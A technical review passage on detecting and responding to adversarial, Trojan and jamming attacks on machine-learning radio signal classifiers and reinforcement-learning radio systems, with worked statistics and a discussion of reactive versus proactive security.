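Adversarial training often falls short even against attacks the designer anticipated. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, report that it raised a modulation classifier's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 48% to only 77%. Adversarially trained classifiers do worse against unfamiliar attacks. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* reports that a classifier trained on projected gradient descent attacks identified only 30% of signals correctly under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and 32% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

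Advocates of detection argue that some attacks will get past any training, so a system should detect suspicious inputs and stop trusting the model on them. A detector needs a reliable description of normal signals, but it does not need the correct answer or the attack's algorithm. Its detection rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs it flags. Papers on radio detectors often leave out one or both rates.

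### Comparing batches of signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller took the side of the jammer whose classifier a transmitter tries to fool by disguising BPSK as QPSK. Their first test uses the peak-to-average power ratio of a signal with samples $s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$\mathrm{PAPR}=\frac{\max_k |s_k|^2}{\frac1N\sum_k |s_k|^2}.$$

Each modulation has its own typical distribution of this ratio. An attack that barely changes the I and Q values can still change the amplitude noticeably. If the classifier labels a run of signals as QPSK but their ratios do not fit the QPSK distribution, the mismatch justifies further tests at the receiver.

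The second test uses the entropy of the classifier's softmax outputs, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability given to class $i$. Entropy is low when the classifier is confident and high when it is not. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. A fully trained classifier was nearly certain about most clean signals, but its outputs for attacked signals were scattered. A classifier trained for only two passes through the data gave scattered outputs for both, so the test needs a well-trained network.

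Both tests then compare a suspicious batch with a clean one using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. If $F_1(u)$ and $F_2(u)$ are the shares of values at or below $u$ in the two batches, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_u |F_1(u)-F_2(u)|.$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same distribution. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller obtained these p-values with the same four modulations, signal length and attack as in the autoencoder experiment.

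| Test | Modulation | 50 attacked against 50 clean | 50 clean against 50 clean | 200 attacked against 200 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-to-average | BPSK | below 0.0001 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 |
| Peak-to-average | QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | below 0.0001 |
| Peak-to-average | 8-PSK | below 0.0001 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| Peak-to-average | 16-QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| Softmax | BPSK | below 0.0001 | 0.67 | below 0.0001 |
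| Softmax | QPSK | below 0.0001 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| Softmax | 8-PSK | below 0.0001 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
| Softmax | 16-QAM | below 0.0001 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |

The softmax test separated attacked from clean signals for every modulation, even with 50 signals. The peak-to-average test missed the attack on 16-QAM with 50 signals. 16-QAM signals have several amplitudes, so the 1,024 samples in each signal are too few to give a stable peak-to-average ratio.

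The comparisons between clean batches are less reassuring. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller treat the p-value as confidence that two batches share a distribution, and they hoped for values near 1 here. But p-values for two clean batches should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an alarm triggered by values below 0.05 would go off for one clean pair in 20. It would have gone off for two of the eight pairs of 50-signal batches. Eight comparisons are too few to establish a false alarm rate, and the paper does not report one. It also does not report a detection rate, which would require repeating the test on many attacked batches.

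The tests need batches because a single signal provides only one value, and a value that is common among attacked signals is usually common among clean ones too, so the attack shows up only in the shape of the distribution. For two batches of $n$ signals, a false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.27 for 50 signals and 0.14 for 200. Detecting a true gap of 0.3 between the distributions therefore takes about 40 signals in each batch, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 370. If the attacker alters only half the signals in a batch, the gap halves and the receiver needs four times as many signals.

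Collecting a batch takes time, because 50 signals of 1,024 samples make 51,200 samples, or roughly 5,000 symbols in this dataset. A receiver that records a million samples a second needs 51 milliseconds for 50 signals and 205 milliseconds for 200, or longer if signals with the relevant label arrive only occasionally. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller had in mind batches lasting hundreds of microseconds or less, which would require recording at least 50 million samples a second. The jammer in their scenario must attack during a packet's preamble, and the packet ends long before the batch is full. The alarm can warn the operator to distrust the next decisions, but it comes too late for those already made.

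### Rejecting a single signal

Neural rejection judges each signal by itself, so it can act before the receiver uses the label. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, the signal first passes through VT-CNN2, but the system takes the features $\xi$ from the network's last layer instead of its answer. It passes them to a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with selected training examples, called support vectors. Each modulation gets the score

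$$S(\xi)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|\xi-\xi_i\|^2}+b .$$

Here $\xi_i$ is a support vector, $y_i$ is +1 if it belongs to that modulation and −1 if it does not, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the vector's influence fades with distance, and $b$ is an offset. If the features lie far from every support vector, the sum is close to zero for all modulations and none scores well. The system gives the signal the label with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects the signal.

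The method relies on attacked signals diverging from clean ones as they pass through the network. The researchers measured the angle between the network's responses to a clean signal and to an altered copy at each layer. For perturbations from the fast gradient method, this angle grew steadily up to the last layer, where random noise of the same power produced a much smaller angle.

Training the network on noisy signals and softened labels raised the estimated change per sample needed to fool the system from 0.00113 to 0.00167, which requires about 2.2 times the power. The softened labels set a target of 0.91 for the correct modulation and 0.009 for each of the other ten.

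The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly, a false alarm rate of 10% on those signals. They then attacked 1,000 signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, assuming the attacker knew both the classifier and the threshold. The table gives the percentage of attacked signals handled successfully at two perturbation-to-signal ratios, for the modulations that the system classified reasonably well without an attack.

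| Modulation | No defence, −20 dB | Rejection, −20 dB | No defence, −10 dB | Rejection, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB | 16 | 98 | 0.1 | 59 |
| CPFSK | 66 | 98 | 1.6 | 34 |
| GFSK | 74 | 89 | 1.3 | 36 |
| AM-DSB | 61 | 86 | 21 | 61 |
| PAM4 | 86 | 83 | 37 | 46 |
| BPSK | 64 | 66 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 64-QAM | 13 | 59 | 0.4 | 34 |
| 8-PSK | 1 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| QPSK | 2 | 31 | 0 | 2 |

Rejection helped a great deal with most modulations at −20 dB. At −10 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the receiver's noise, it gave almost no protection to BPSK, 8-PSK and QPSK, which are among the most common digital modulations. The success figures with the defence count both attacked signals that the system rejected and those it labelled correctly. The paper does not separate the two, so these figures are not detection rates.

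The same design works to some extent against the fixed waveform of a universal attack. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) built each waveform from 50 training signals. They went through the signals in turn, adjusted the waveform slightly for each one it did not yet cause the network to misclassify, and scaled the result back to the permitted power. Over ten such attacks on 5,490 signals at 10 dB, the defended system was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network when the perturbation was as strong as the noise. It again rejected 10% of the clean signals it had classified correctly. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) reports better results from combining rejection with adversarial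 training.

### Finding Trojans in the training data

A Trojan trigger that rotates a signal's phase doesn't change its amplitudes or its peak-to-average ratio, so a detector that relies on that ratio would miss it. Detectors, like hardened models, work against only some kinds of attack.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, planted such a trigger in a classifier that distinguished 16-QAM from 8-PSK. They rotated some 16-QAM training signals and labelled them 8-PSK. Poisoning 100 signals, 10% of the total, made over 90% of triggered signals pass as 8-PSK at every signal-to-noise ratio they tested. They first tried to harden the classifier by adding random rotations to the training signals. At 10 dB this cut accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, and rotating the received signals as well cut it to 37%.

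They then looked for poisoned signals among the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The first method measures how far each value $X_i$ lies from the median $\hat X$, relative to the median absolute deviation:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}\,|X_i-\hat X|,\qquad \text{anomaly index}=\frac{|X_i-\hat X|}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}} .$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A value with an index above 2 counts as an outlier, and about 5% of normally distributed clean values would exceed that threshold. For example, the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 20 have a median of 10 and a median deviation of 1, which gives 20 an index of 6.7. Yet 20 is slightly less than two standard deviations from the mean, because it inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

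The method worked when the attacker had poisoned 480 training signals per label (60%), but an attacker has little reason to poison that many if 10% is enough. With 48 poisoned signals per label (6%), there was no statistically significant difference between the clean and poisoned signals.

The second method did better. It uses t-SNE to map the activations to two or three dimensions so that similar ones end up close together, then trains a support vector machine to separate clean from poisoned points. With 80 poisoned signals, it was more than 98% accurate. However, the paper does not give separate detection and false alarm rates, and accuracy alone can be misleading. If one signal in ten was poisoned, calling every signal clean would be 90% accurate. The support vector machine also has to learn from points already marked as clean or poisoned, and a defender who suspects an unknown Trojan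 may not have any. Delay hardly matters here, because the defender can inspect the training data before using the model.

### Watching the rewards

Some radio systems keep learning while they operate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the reward that follows. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) studies a base station that uses this method for network slicing, which divides radio resources among services with different needs. An outside attacker cannot access the station's internal records, but it can jam a transmission so that a good decision earns no reward. The station can treat this drop in reward as a sign of an attack.

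*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021) proposes an alarm called Q-Protect for such a station. The station stores the expected reward of each action in a table and keeps a running average of the rewards it receives. If the average drops by 10%, the station stops updating the table so that jamming cannot corrupt the stored values. If the average covers 1,000 slots of 0.23 milliseconds and an attack halves the reward, the alarm goes off after about 200 slots, or 46 milliseconds. A longer average would react more slowly, but a brief dip would be less likely to set off the alarm.

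In the simulation, the station had 11 blocks of spectrum to allocate and the attacker could jam one to five at a time. Without a defence, the station's performance took 0.24 to 0.48 seconds to recover after the jamming stopped. Q-Protect shortened the recovery when the attacker jammed three or more blocks, but made little difference when it jammed one. According to the paper, the randomised and combined schemes reduced the loss of reward in most cases, but it does not claim this for Q-Protect alone. The paper does not report how often a drop of 10% occurs without an attack.

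*Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) studies a user who picks one of 16 channels in each time slot, when only two are good. The user normally found a good channel over 85% of the time, but a jammer that learns cut this to 14%. To defend against the jammer, the user checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots. If accuracy is below 40%, it switches to another policy, trained in advance to choose channels in a very different order. This raised average accuracy to about 52%.

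But accuracy also falls when the channels themselves change, and then the right response is to retrain, which is slow (the original training took 500,000 slots). Wang, Zhong and colleagues therefore used switching policies as a second test. Under jamming, accuracy with the alternative policies fluctuated around 55% and stayed above 20%. When the researchers shuffled the order in which channels became good, accuracy fell almost to zero. A user can therefore switch first and retrain only if switching fails. In their demonstration, the user began switching at slot 2,000 and moved to a stronger defence against jamming at slot 10,000, so a confident diagnosis took 8,000 slots.

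### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a detected attack is to discard the input. This suits a receiver that listens in on an opponent's transmissions, because the receiver avoids wasting computation on decoding a signal whose modulation it has probably misread. It works less well for a base station that shares a channel with radar, because the station must still either transmit or stay silent. Silence protects the radar, but if an attacker wants to keep the station off the air, setting off the detector works as well as fooling the classifier.

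The system can also fall back on a conventional classifier, which applies fixed rules to features that engineers chose by hand. An attack computed from a neural network's gradients is not designed to fool those rules. However, conventional classifiers are usually less accurate, which is why designers replaced them. A system that learns from rewards can similarly stop learning or load an older policy. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021) load older policies for several users who choose both channels and transmit power, selecting the saved models whose sequences of choices have least in common.

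Checking against another receiver can help because the attacker has to fit the perturbation to each receiver's channel. This does not help when the attacker is the transmitter, since the signal and perturbation travel together to every receiver. A second classifier that works differently may still help. Adesina and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on models trained on signals over time do not necessarily work against models trained on the signals' frequencies.

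Finally, the system can try to clean the signal. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method* trains a network to remove noise, using only clean signals. It mixes each clean signal $x$ with random noise $z$,

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,z ,$$

so that $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is the clean signal. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and produces an estimate $\hat x$ of the clean signal. Training minimises the average of

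$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|^2}{(1-t)^2},$$

which penalises errors most when the signal needed little cleaning. During operation, the receiver passes each incoming signal through the network once, with a fixed starting value of $t$, and classifies the result. The starting value tells the network how much noise to assume. If signal and noise have equal power before mixing, 0.85 corresponds to noise 15 dB below the signal, and 0.70 to noise 7 dB below it.

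The researchers tested the method on 24 modulations at 10 dB. The table gives the percentage accuracy for three starting values under the strongest setting of each attack.

| Attack | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 70 | 80 |
| Projected gradient descent | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Momentum iterative method (which accumulates past gradients) | 29 | 23 | 19 |
| AutoAttack (a set of four attacks) | 27 | 38 | 37 |
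| DeepFool | 34 | 60 | 72 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 36 | 61 | 71 |

The researchers chose a setting of 0.85 without using information about the attack. At that setting, accuracy under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner was about twice that of adversarial training. The gain against projected gradient descent was smaller but still at least a fifth. The method has limits, as fewer than a quarter of signals were classified correctly under the momentum attack.

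This defence cleans every signal, attacked or not, so it is proactive in how it is triggered. It does not need a detector, but one would improve it. Moving from the 0.90 setting to the stronger 0.85 setting lowers accuracy on unattacked signals by ten percentage points, and without a detector the receiver loses that accuracy all the time. If a detector with a 10% false alarm rate sent only suspicious signals through the stronger setting, accuracy on unattacked signals would stay near 79%, provided that the flagged signals were no harder to classify than the rest. Knowing the type and strength of the attack would help less against projected gradient descent, where the best starting value would add only about two to three points.

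### Fading and interference can look like attacks

The main objection to detection is that a detector trained on normal signals will also flag unusual but harmless ones, such as those received when a lorry blocks the antenna, and operators will soon ignore a detector that often raises false alarms. Sagduyu and colleagues list channels, traffic, interference and radio hardware among the reasons signals in use differ from those in training, and new types of signal can also appear.

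The wireless channel affects the detectors to different degrees. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller argue that the peak-to-average test should still work over the air, because attenuation alone scales the peak and the average equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Their results come from synthetic data, though, and echoes add delayed copies of the signal that can change its peaks. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues expect the softmax test to give different results over the air, because the channel shifts the classifier's outputs even without an attack.

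Larger batches do not solve the problem, because they let smaller harmless changes set off the alarm and give the channel more time to change while the receiver collects the signals. Suppose a change in the weather moves the distribution of a clean signal's ratios by a gap of 0.1. At a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold for 200 signals is 0.14, so the test will usually miss the change. For 400 signals, the threshold is just under 0.1, and the test will raise an alarm at least about half the time.

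The measurements of the network's layers are encouraging for neural rejection, since random noise moved the last layer's features much less than an attack of the same power did. The researchers also report that the system withstood jamming with random noise. However, if they scored that test like the others, they counted a rejected signal as a success, so the result does not show how often ordinary noise causes a rejection.

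Most of the evidence also comes from tests at a single signal-to-noise ratio, 10 dB. This includes the tests of neural rejection, the denoiser and the Trojan detectors, although the Trojan attack itself worked across the whole range of ratios. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* adds a second dataset, also at 10 dB, with Rician fading, in which a strong direct signal arrives with weaker echoes. At lower ratios, clean signals produce more scattered features, so a threshold that rejects 10% of them at 10 dB would probably reject more.

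Of these experiments, only the one by Wang, Zhong and colleagues compared an attack with an innocent change, and its detector distinguished the two. The experiment covered one jammer and one altered channel pattern, and the detector worked by trying a response and observing the result, which a classifier of single signals cannot do. For the other detectors, the objection remains unanswered until someone measures their false alarms across realistic channels. A receiver could reduce those alarms by keeping a separate threshold for each signal-to-noise ratio and regularly refreshing its clean reference signals, but any attack under way during a refresh would become part of the reference.

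## The case for learning from past attacks

A detector that stops an attack leaves the model as vulnerable as before, and the attacker can return with an improved attack. The defender can instead learn from each attack. Critics dismiss this as chasing bugs, because the defender always seems to prepare for the previous attack.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved that a defender can avoid this trap by learning from all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one. Such a defender eventually does almost as well as the best fixed defence that anyone could have chosen in advance, even with complete knowledge of the system. They were writing for corporate security managers, whose systems have more weaknesses than they can afford to fix. The theorem helps a radio network only if the network meets the theorem's conditions.

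### The attack graph and the theorem

The model represents a system as a graph. Each vertex is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack $a$ is a path from a starting vertex, and the attacker collects a reward at every vertex it reaches. The defender has a fixed budget $B$ and spends an amount $d(e)$ on each edge $e$. This spending makes the attack more expensive but never impossible:

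$$\mathrm{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\in a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)},\qquad \mathrm{ROA}(a,d)=\frac{\mathrm{payoff}(a)}{\mathrm{cost}(a,d)} .$$

The attack surface $w(e)$ measures how hard an edge is to defend. The defender tries to push the return on attack (ROA) low enough that the attacker gives up or goes elsewhere.

Barth and colleagues consider a web server with a database behind it. The web server has an attack surface of 1 and a reward of 1, and the database has an attack surface of 1/9 and a reward of 9. The returns they report imply a defence budget of 2. If the defender splits the budget equally, an attacker can take the web server at a cost of 1 and earn 1, or take both at a cost of 10 and earn 10, so the return is 1 either way. If the defender spends everything on the web server, the attacker can take both at a cost of 2 and earn 10, a return of 5. If the defender spends everything on the database,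 the attacker can take the web server at no cost, so the return is unlimited.

The two sides then play this game repeatedly. In each round the defender divides its budget, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and their attack surfaces, but never learns the rewards. Let $N_t(e)$ be the number of attacks up to round $t$ that used edge $e$. The defender's next division gives edge $e$ the share

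$$P_{t+1}(e)=\frac{\beta^{-N_t(e)/w(e)}}{\sum_{e'}\beta^{-N_t(e')/w(e')}},\qquad 0<\beta<1 .$$

In this multiplicative update, each attack multiplies the weight of the edges it used by a fixed factor. With $\beta=1/2$ and $w=1$, the weight doubles. A smaller $\beta$ moves the budget faster.

The theorem compares the attacker's total payoff divided by its total cost under this rule with the same figure under a fixed defence $d^\star$. For any $\varepsilon>0$, if the game lasts long enough,

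$$\frac{\mathrm{ROA}(\text{learning defender})}{\mathrm{ROA}(d^\star)}\le 1+\varepsilon .$$

The left side is called the competitive ratio. The result holds for every fixed defence, including the one that would have been best against the attacks that occurred. It also holds for every sequence of attacks, even if the attacker knows the rule or behaves irrationally. Barth and colleagues also show that no reactive rule can do much better, because in some games the best fixed defence does slightly better than every reactive rule.

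### Two routes over four rounds

Suppose an attacker can mislead a network controller through false measurements from phones (route A) or a malicious xApp (route B). Both routes have an attack surface of 1, and every attack earns the attacker 6. The defender has 12 units of checking effort, splits them equally at first and uses $\beta=1/2$. The attacker always takes the route that takes less effort to attack, and chooses A first. The table compares this defender with one who moves all 12 units to the last route attacked.

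| Round | Route attacked | Learner's budget on A and B | Cost to attacker | Last-attack defender's budget on A and B | Cost to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| 2 | B | 8 and 4 | 4 | 12 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 6 and 6 | 6 | 0 and 12 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 8 and 4 | 4 | 12 and 0 | 0 |

The attacker earns 24 in both cases. It pays 20 against the learner, for a return of 1.2, and 6 against the last-attack defender, for a return of 4. Against any fixed division of the budget, it would have paid 24 over these four attacks, for a return of 1, so the competitive ratios are 1.2 and 4. After 100 such rounds, the learner's ratio would still be 1.2, but the last-attack defender's would be 100, because the attacker pays nothing against it after the first round.

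Moving the whole budget to the route last attacked works well against an attacker who keeps using the same route. If all four attacks came by route A, the attacker's total cost would be 42 against the last-attack defender, about 34 against the learner and 48 against the best fixed defence, which puts everything on A. But an attacker who can see the budget has no reason to keep using the same route.

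With $\beta$ fixed at 1/2, the learner never gets closer than 1.2 to the fixed defence when the attacker alternates. The full algorithm therefore makes smaller adjustments as evidence accumulates, by setting

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln n/(s+1)}}$$

after $s$ attacks on $n$ known edges. For two edges, $\beta$ rises from about 0.6 after two attacks to 0.9 after 100. The full algorithm also starts without knowing any of the routes and spends nothing on a route until someone attacks it, so the first attack by each route is free.

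The number of rounds that the theorem requires is

$$T\ge\left(\frac{13}{\sqrt2}\Big(1+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)W\right)^2\ln|E| ,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $W$ is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the starting vertex. It grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, faster than the $1/\varepsilon$ mentioned in the paper's introduction. In the two-route example, a ratio of 2 requires about 940 attacks, and a ratio of 1.1 requires about 28,000.

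These figures are very cautious. Barth and colleagues also prove that the attacker's average profit per attack exceeds its profit against any fixed defence by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\,(\ln|E|+\overline{w^{-1}})}{T} ,$$

where $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is the average of $1/w(e)$. After 240 attacks in the example, this bound is about 0.54 units. The best fixed defence always costs the attacker at least 6 units per attack on average, because one of the two routes must carry at least half the attacks. A shortfall of 0.54 from 6 keeps the ratio below 1.1. So the learner comes within 10% of the best fixed defence after a few hundred attacks, if it can survive that many.

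### When learning beats planning

The theorem compares the learner with a fixed defence built on complete knowledge, which real planners lack. Suppose a controller has 20 equally exposed interfaces and the attacker gains from only one. A planner who cannot identify that interface spreads the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is 20 times higher than if the planner knew. The learner finds the interface by observing where the attacks go.

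A planner can also mistake what the attacker wants. In another of Barth and colleagues' examples, a defender with a budget of 9 expects an attacker who maximises profit, and spends it all on the more valuable of two routes. The attacker can then make a profit of 1 on either route. But the undefended route takes no effort to attack, so an attacker who maximises return on effort gets an infinite return. The learner uses the same rule against both attackers.

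Finally, a planner may guard against attacks that never come. If a software company finds five equally severe flaws in its product, a planner gives them equal attention, while a learner concentrates on the one that attackers exploit. Similarly, adversarial training of a modulation classifier against an attack that nobody uses takes computing time and may lower accuracy on ordinary signals. The argument is weaker for flaws that take few resources to fix, because waiting saves little.

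### Whether radio networks meet the conditions

The learner needs a record of every attack and the route it took. A company can often reconstruct this from its logs. This is much harder for a radio, because a perturbation weaker than the noise leaves no obvious trace, and a receiver that mistakes QPSK for 16-QAM has no correct label to check against. The learner therefore depends on a run-time detector, whose errors misdirect the budget. In the two-route example, three false alarms on route A would leave only 1.3 of the 12 units on route B. If the detector also missed attacks by route B, the attacker could keep using that weakly defended route and the learner would never correct the allocation.

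The defender must also be able to move the budget easily. Some defences in a radio network allow this, since an operator can quickly change how much computing time each check gets or how much weight each sensor has. But shifting a neural network's trained robustness from one kind of attack to another requires retraining. The model also assumes that defending one route affects the others only by using up budget, whereas retraining a classifier against one attack can change its response to all the others.

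Barth and colleagues also assume that each extra unit of budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. They defend this as a manager's view of many small repairs, but accept that a single repair is closer to all-or-nothing. For example, closing a hole in an xApp's access controls does little until the repair is complete, and further spending on it then adds nothing.

Reactive defence works only if no single loss is ruinous. Barth and colleagues concede that it is poorly suited to catastrophic attacks, because there may be no next round. Misreading the modulation of one signal usually loses some data, and the receiver can try again, but a base station that interferes with a military radar may do too much harm the first time. The problem is worse when a system has many undiscovered weaknesses, because a reactive defender protects each one only after it has been attacked. A system with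 20 such weaknesses may have to suffer 20 successful attacks before it defends them all.

Radio provides plenty of rounds. If an attacker targeted every decision of an xApp, 240 attacks would take between 2.4 seconds and 4 minutes, depending on how often the xApp acts. An attacker who attacks once a month would take 20 years, and by then the network would have changed. Barth and colleagues advise managers to discount older attacks exponentially, which seems sensible in a changing network, but the algorithm in their theorem weights every attack equally.

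### Channel hopping against jammers

*Jamming Mitigation in Multi-Radio Wireless Networks* (Khattab, Mosse and Melhem, 2008) directly compares reactive and proactive defence in radio, but against jamming and not attacks on learned models. Both defences change channel to escape the jammer. A reactive radio stays on its channel until it detects jamming, then hops to another chosen at random. A proactive radio hops on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone is jamming it.

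*A Defense Framework Against Denial-of-Service in Computer Networks*, Khattab's doctoral dissertation (2008), models a scanning jammer, which checks each channel for traffic and stays when it finds some, and a sweeping jammer, which spends a fixed time on each channel without checking. It measures the blocking probability, the share of time the network cannot communicate. Availability is one minus that probability.

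For a single radio facing a scanning jammer, the blocking probability of reactive hopping is

$$P=\frac{\delta_d+1}{(\delta_d+1)+\tfrac{n}{2}(\delta_x+1)} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of channels, $\delta_d$ is the time the radio takes to detect jamming, and $\delta_x$ is the time the jammer takes to check a channel. Both times are in units of the time it takes to hop. The numerator is how long the jammer blocks the radio before the radio escapes, and the second term in the denominator is the average time the jammer then takes to find it again.

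With 12 channels and $\delta_x=\delta_d=1$, the jammer blocks a reactive radio 14% of the time. A proactive radio hopping at the best possible rate would lose 29% of its time, according to Khattab's formula for proactive hopping. If detection takes 7 units, the reactive radio loses 40%, while the proactive radio still loses 29%. The reactive radio keeps its advantage only if it detects jamming within about 3.8 units.

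That condition may be hard to meet. *Modeling of the Channel-Hopping Anti-Jamming Defense in Multi-Radio Wireless Networks* (Khattab, Mossé and Melhem, 2008) reports that changing channel can take tens of microseconds, while detecting jamming can take up to seconds. If the jammer could check a channel as quickly as the radio hops, it would block such a slow reactive radio almost all the time. The defender's reaction time matters only relative to the attacker's, so the figure would return to 14% if the jammer took as long to check a channel as the radio took to detect jamming.

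A sweeping jammer is easier to resist. If the jammer leaves each channel before the radio can detect it, the radio does best by staying on its current channel. If the jammer changes channel every 10 time units and detection takes 7, it blocks the reactive radio 6.7% of the time, compared with at least 7.5% of the time with any hopping schedule.

Khattab simulated devices with several radios because the mathematics became intractable. Each run lasted about a million time slots, and each result is the average of ten runs. By default there were 12 channels, three communicating radios and three jamming radios. Detection took seven slots and a hop took one. The proactive radios hopped every 10 slots. The simulation counted communication as blocked only when every radio was jammed.

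With one radio, the two defences performed about equally against the scanning jammer. With more radios, reactive hopping did better against every jammer. It also did at least as well when Khattab varied the number of channels, the detection time and the hopping schedule.

Part of this advantage comes from the design of the proactive defence. All its radios hop at the same moment and spend one slot in ten hopping, so communication stops at least 10% of the time even without a jammer. Radios that took turns to hop would avoid most of that loss.

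Khattab and colleagues modelled the choice of strategies as a max-min game. The attacker picks the most damaging of scanning, fast sweeping and slow sweeping, and the defender picks the defence that performs better in its worst case. When the payoff was availability, scanning did the most damage and reactive hopping was the better defence. There was almost no difference between the defences when the payoff was energy efficiency.

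The comparison supports waiting for evidence of an attack if detection is fast. It provides no evidence for learning from past attacks, because the reactive radio follows the same rule however many times it has been jammed. *Reinforcement Learning for Reactive Jamming Mitigation* (Lichtman and Reed, 2014), which also concerns jamming, comes closer to Barth and colleagues' learner. The proposed radio learns in real time when to hop and when to stay silent while a jammer reacts to it, so designers don't need to program a response to each type of jammer.

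### How quickly a classifier can learn

A classifier learns from an attack by changing its parameters, which takes longer than hopping to another channel. The simplest method is to add the attacked signals to the training set and retrain from scratch. This needs labelled examples of the new attack, and the old model remains in use and vulnerable until the new one is ready.

Training the existing model on only the new signals is quicker, but it can make the model forget what it learned earlier. Gradient descent changes whichever parameters reduce the loss on the current examples, even if performance on earlier tasks depends on them. A classifier updated after an attack on QPSK may then misclassify ordinary 64-QAM, or become vulnerable again to an attack it had learned to resist. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and methods that try to avoid it are called continual learning.

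One such method, elastic weight consolidation, makes important parameters harder to change. If $\theta^{*}$ are the parameters after the old training, the new training minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ of parameter $i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers on the old data. It is large if a small change in the parameter would alter those answers a lot. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. With $\lambda=1$, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i=100$, but only 0.005 if $F_i=1$. Learning the new lesson therefore mostly changes parameters that have little effect on the old skills.

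The penalty needs only the old parameters and their importance, so a receiver with little memory does not have to store the old signals. But with each round of training, the penalty discourages changes to more parameters, which leaves less capacity for learning in the next round. It also applies whether the learned behaviour is useful or malicious, so if the old training data contained a Trojan, the penalty would protect the parameters that make the Trojan work.

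Another approach is to prepare the model before deployment so that it can learn quickly afterwards. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* does this with meta-learning. It combines 11 substitute networks with five attack methods, which gives 55 kinds of attacked signal, and uses 50 of them for training. In each training round, the model takes one or more small steps on some signals from one kind of attack (the support set), and the method then measures its loss on other signals from the same attack (the query set):

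$$\theta_i'=\theta-\eta_1\nabla_\theta L^{\,i}_{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_2\nabla_\theta\sum_i L^{\,i}_{\text{query}}(\theta_i') .$$

The constants $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes. The second formula updates the starting point $\theta$ according to how well the model performs after adapting, so training moves $\theta$ towards values from which the model can adapt with only a few examples.

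After deployment, the model adapts to a new channel and a new attack together, using a few labelled signals and many unlabelled ones. The labels come from pilots, which are known signals that a transmitter sends so that the receiver can measure the channel. A second network learns to distinguish old data from new by their features, while the classifier learns features that make the two hard to distinguish, so that what it learned from the old data still applies. The classifier also keeps training on the old labelled data, which should limit forgetting.

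The researchers trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01a, a larger dataset with more difficult simulated channels, using the seven modulations common to both. The test signals carried the five kinds of attack left out of training. The table compares models that were prepared differently before adapting in this way. It gives each model's error rate, then the number of labelled signals per modulation and the computing time the model needed to reach roughly the same accuracy.

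| Preparation before deployment | Errors without adapting | Errors with 5 labelled signals per modulation | Errors with 10 | Signals needed for similar accuracy | Adaptation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 | over 200 | 16.8 s |
| Training on clean signals | 79.6 | 62.4 | 56.1 | 26 | 2.9 s |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 55.8 | 52.0 | 15 | 1.7 s |
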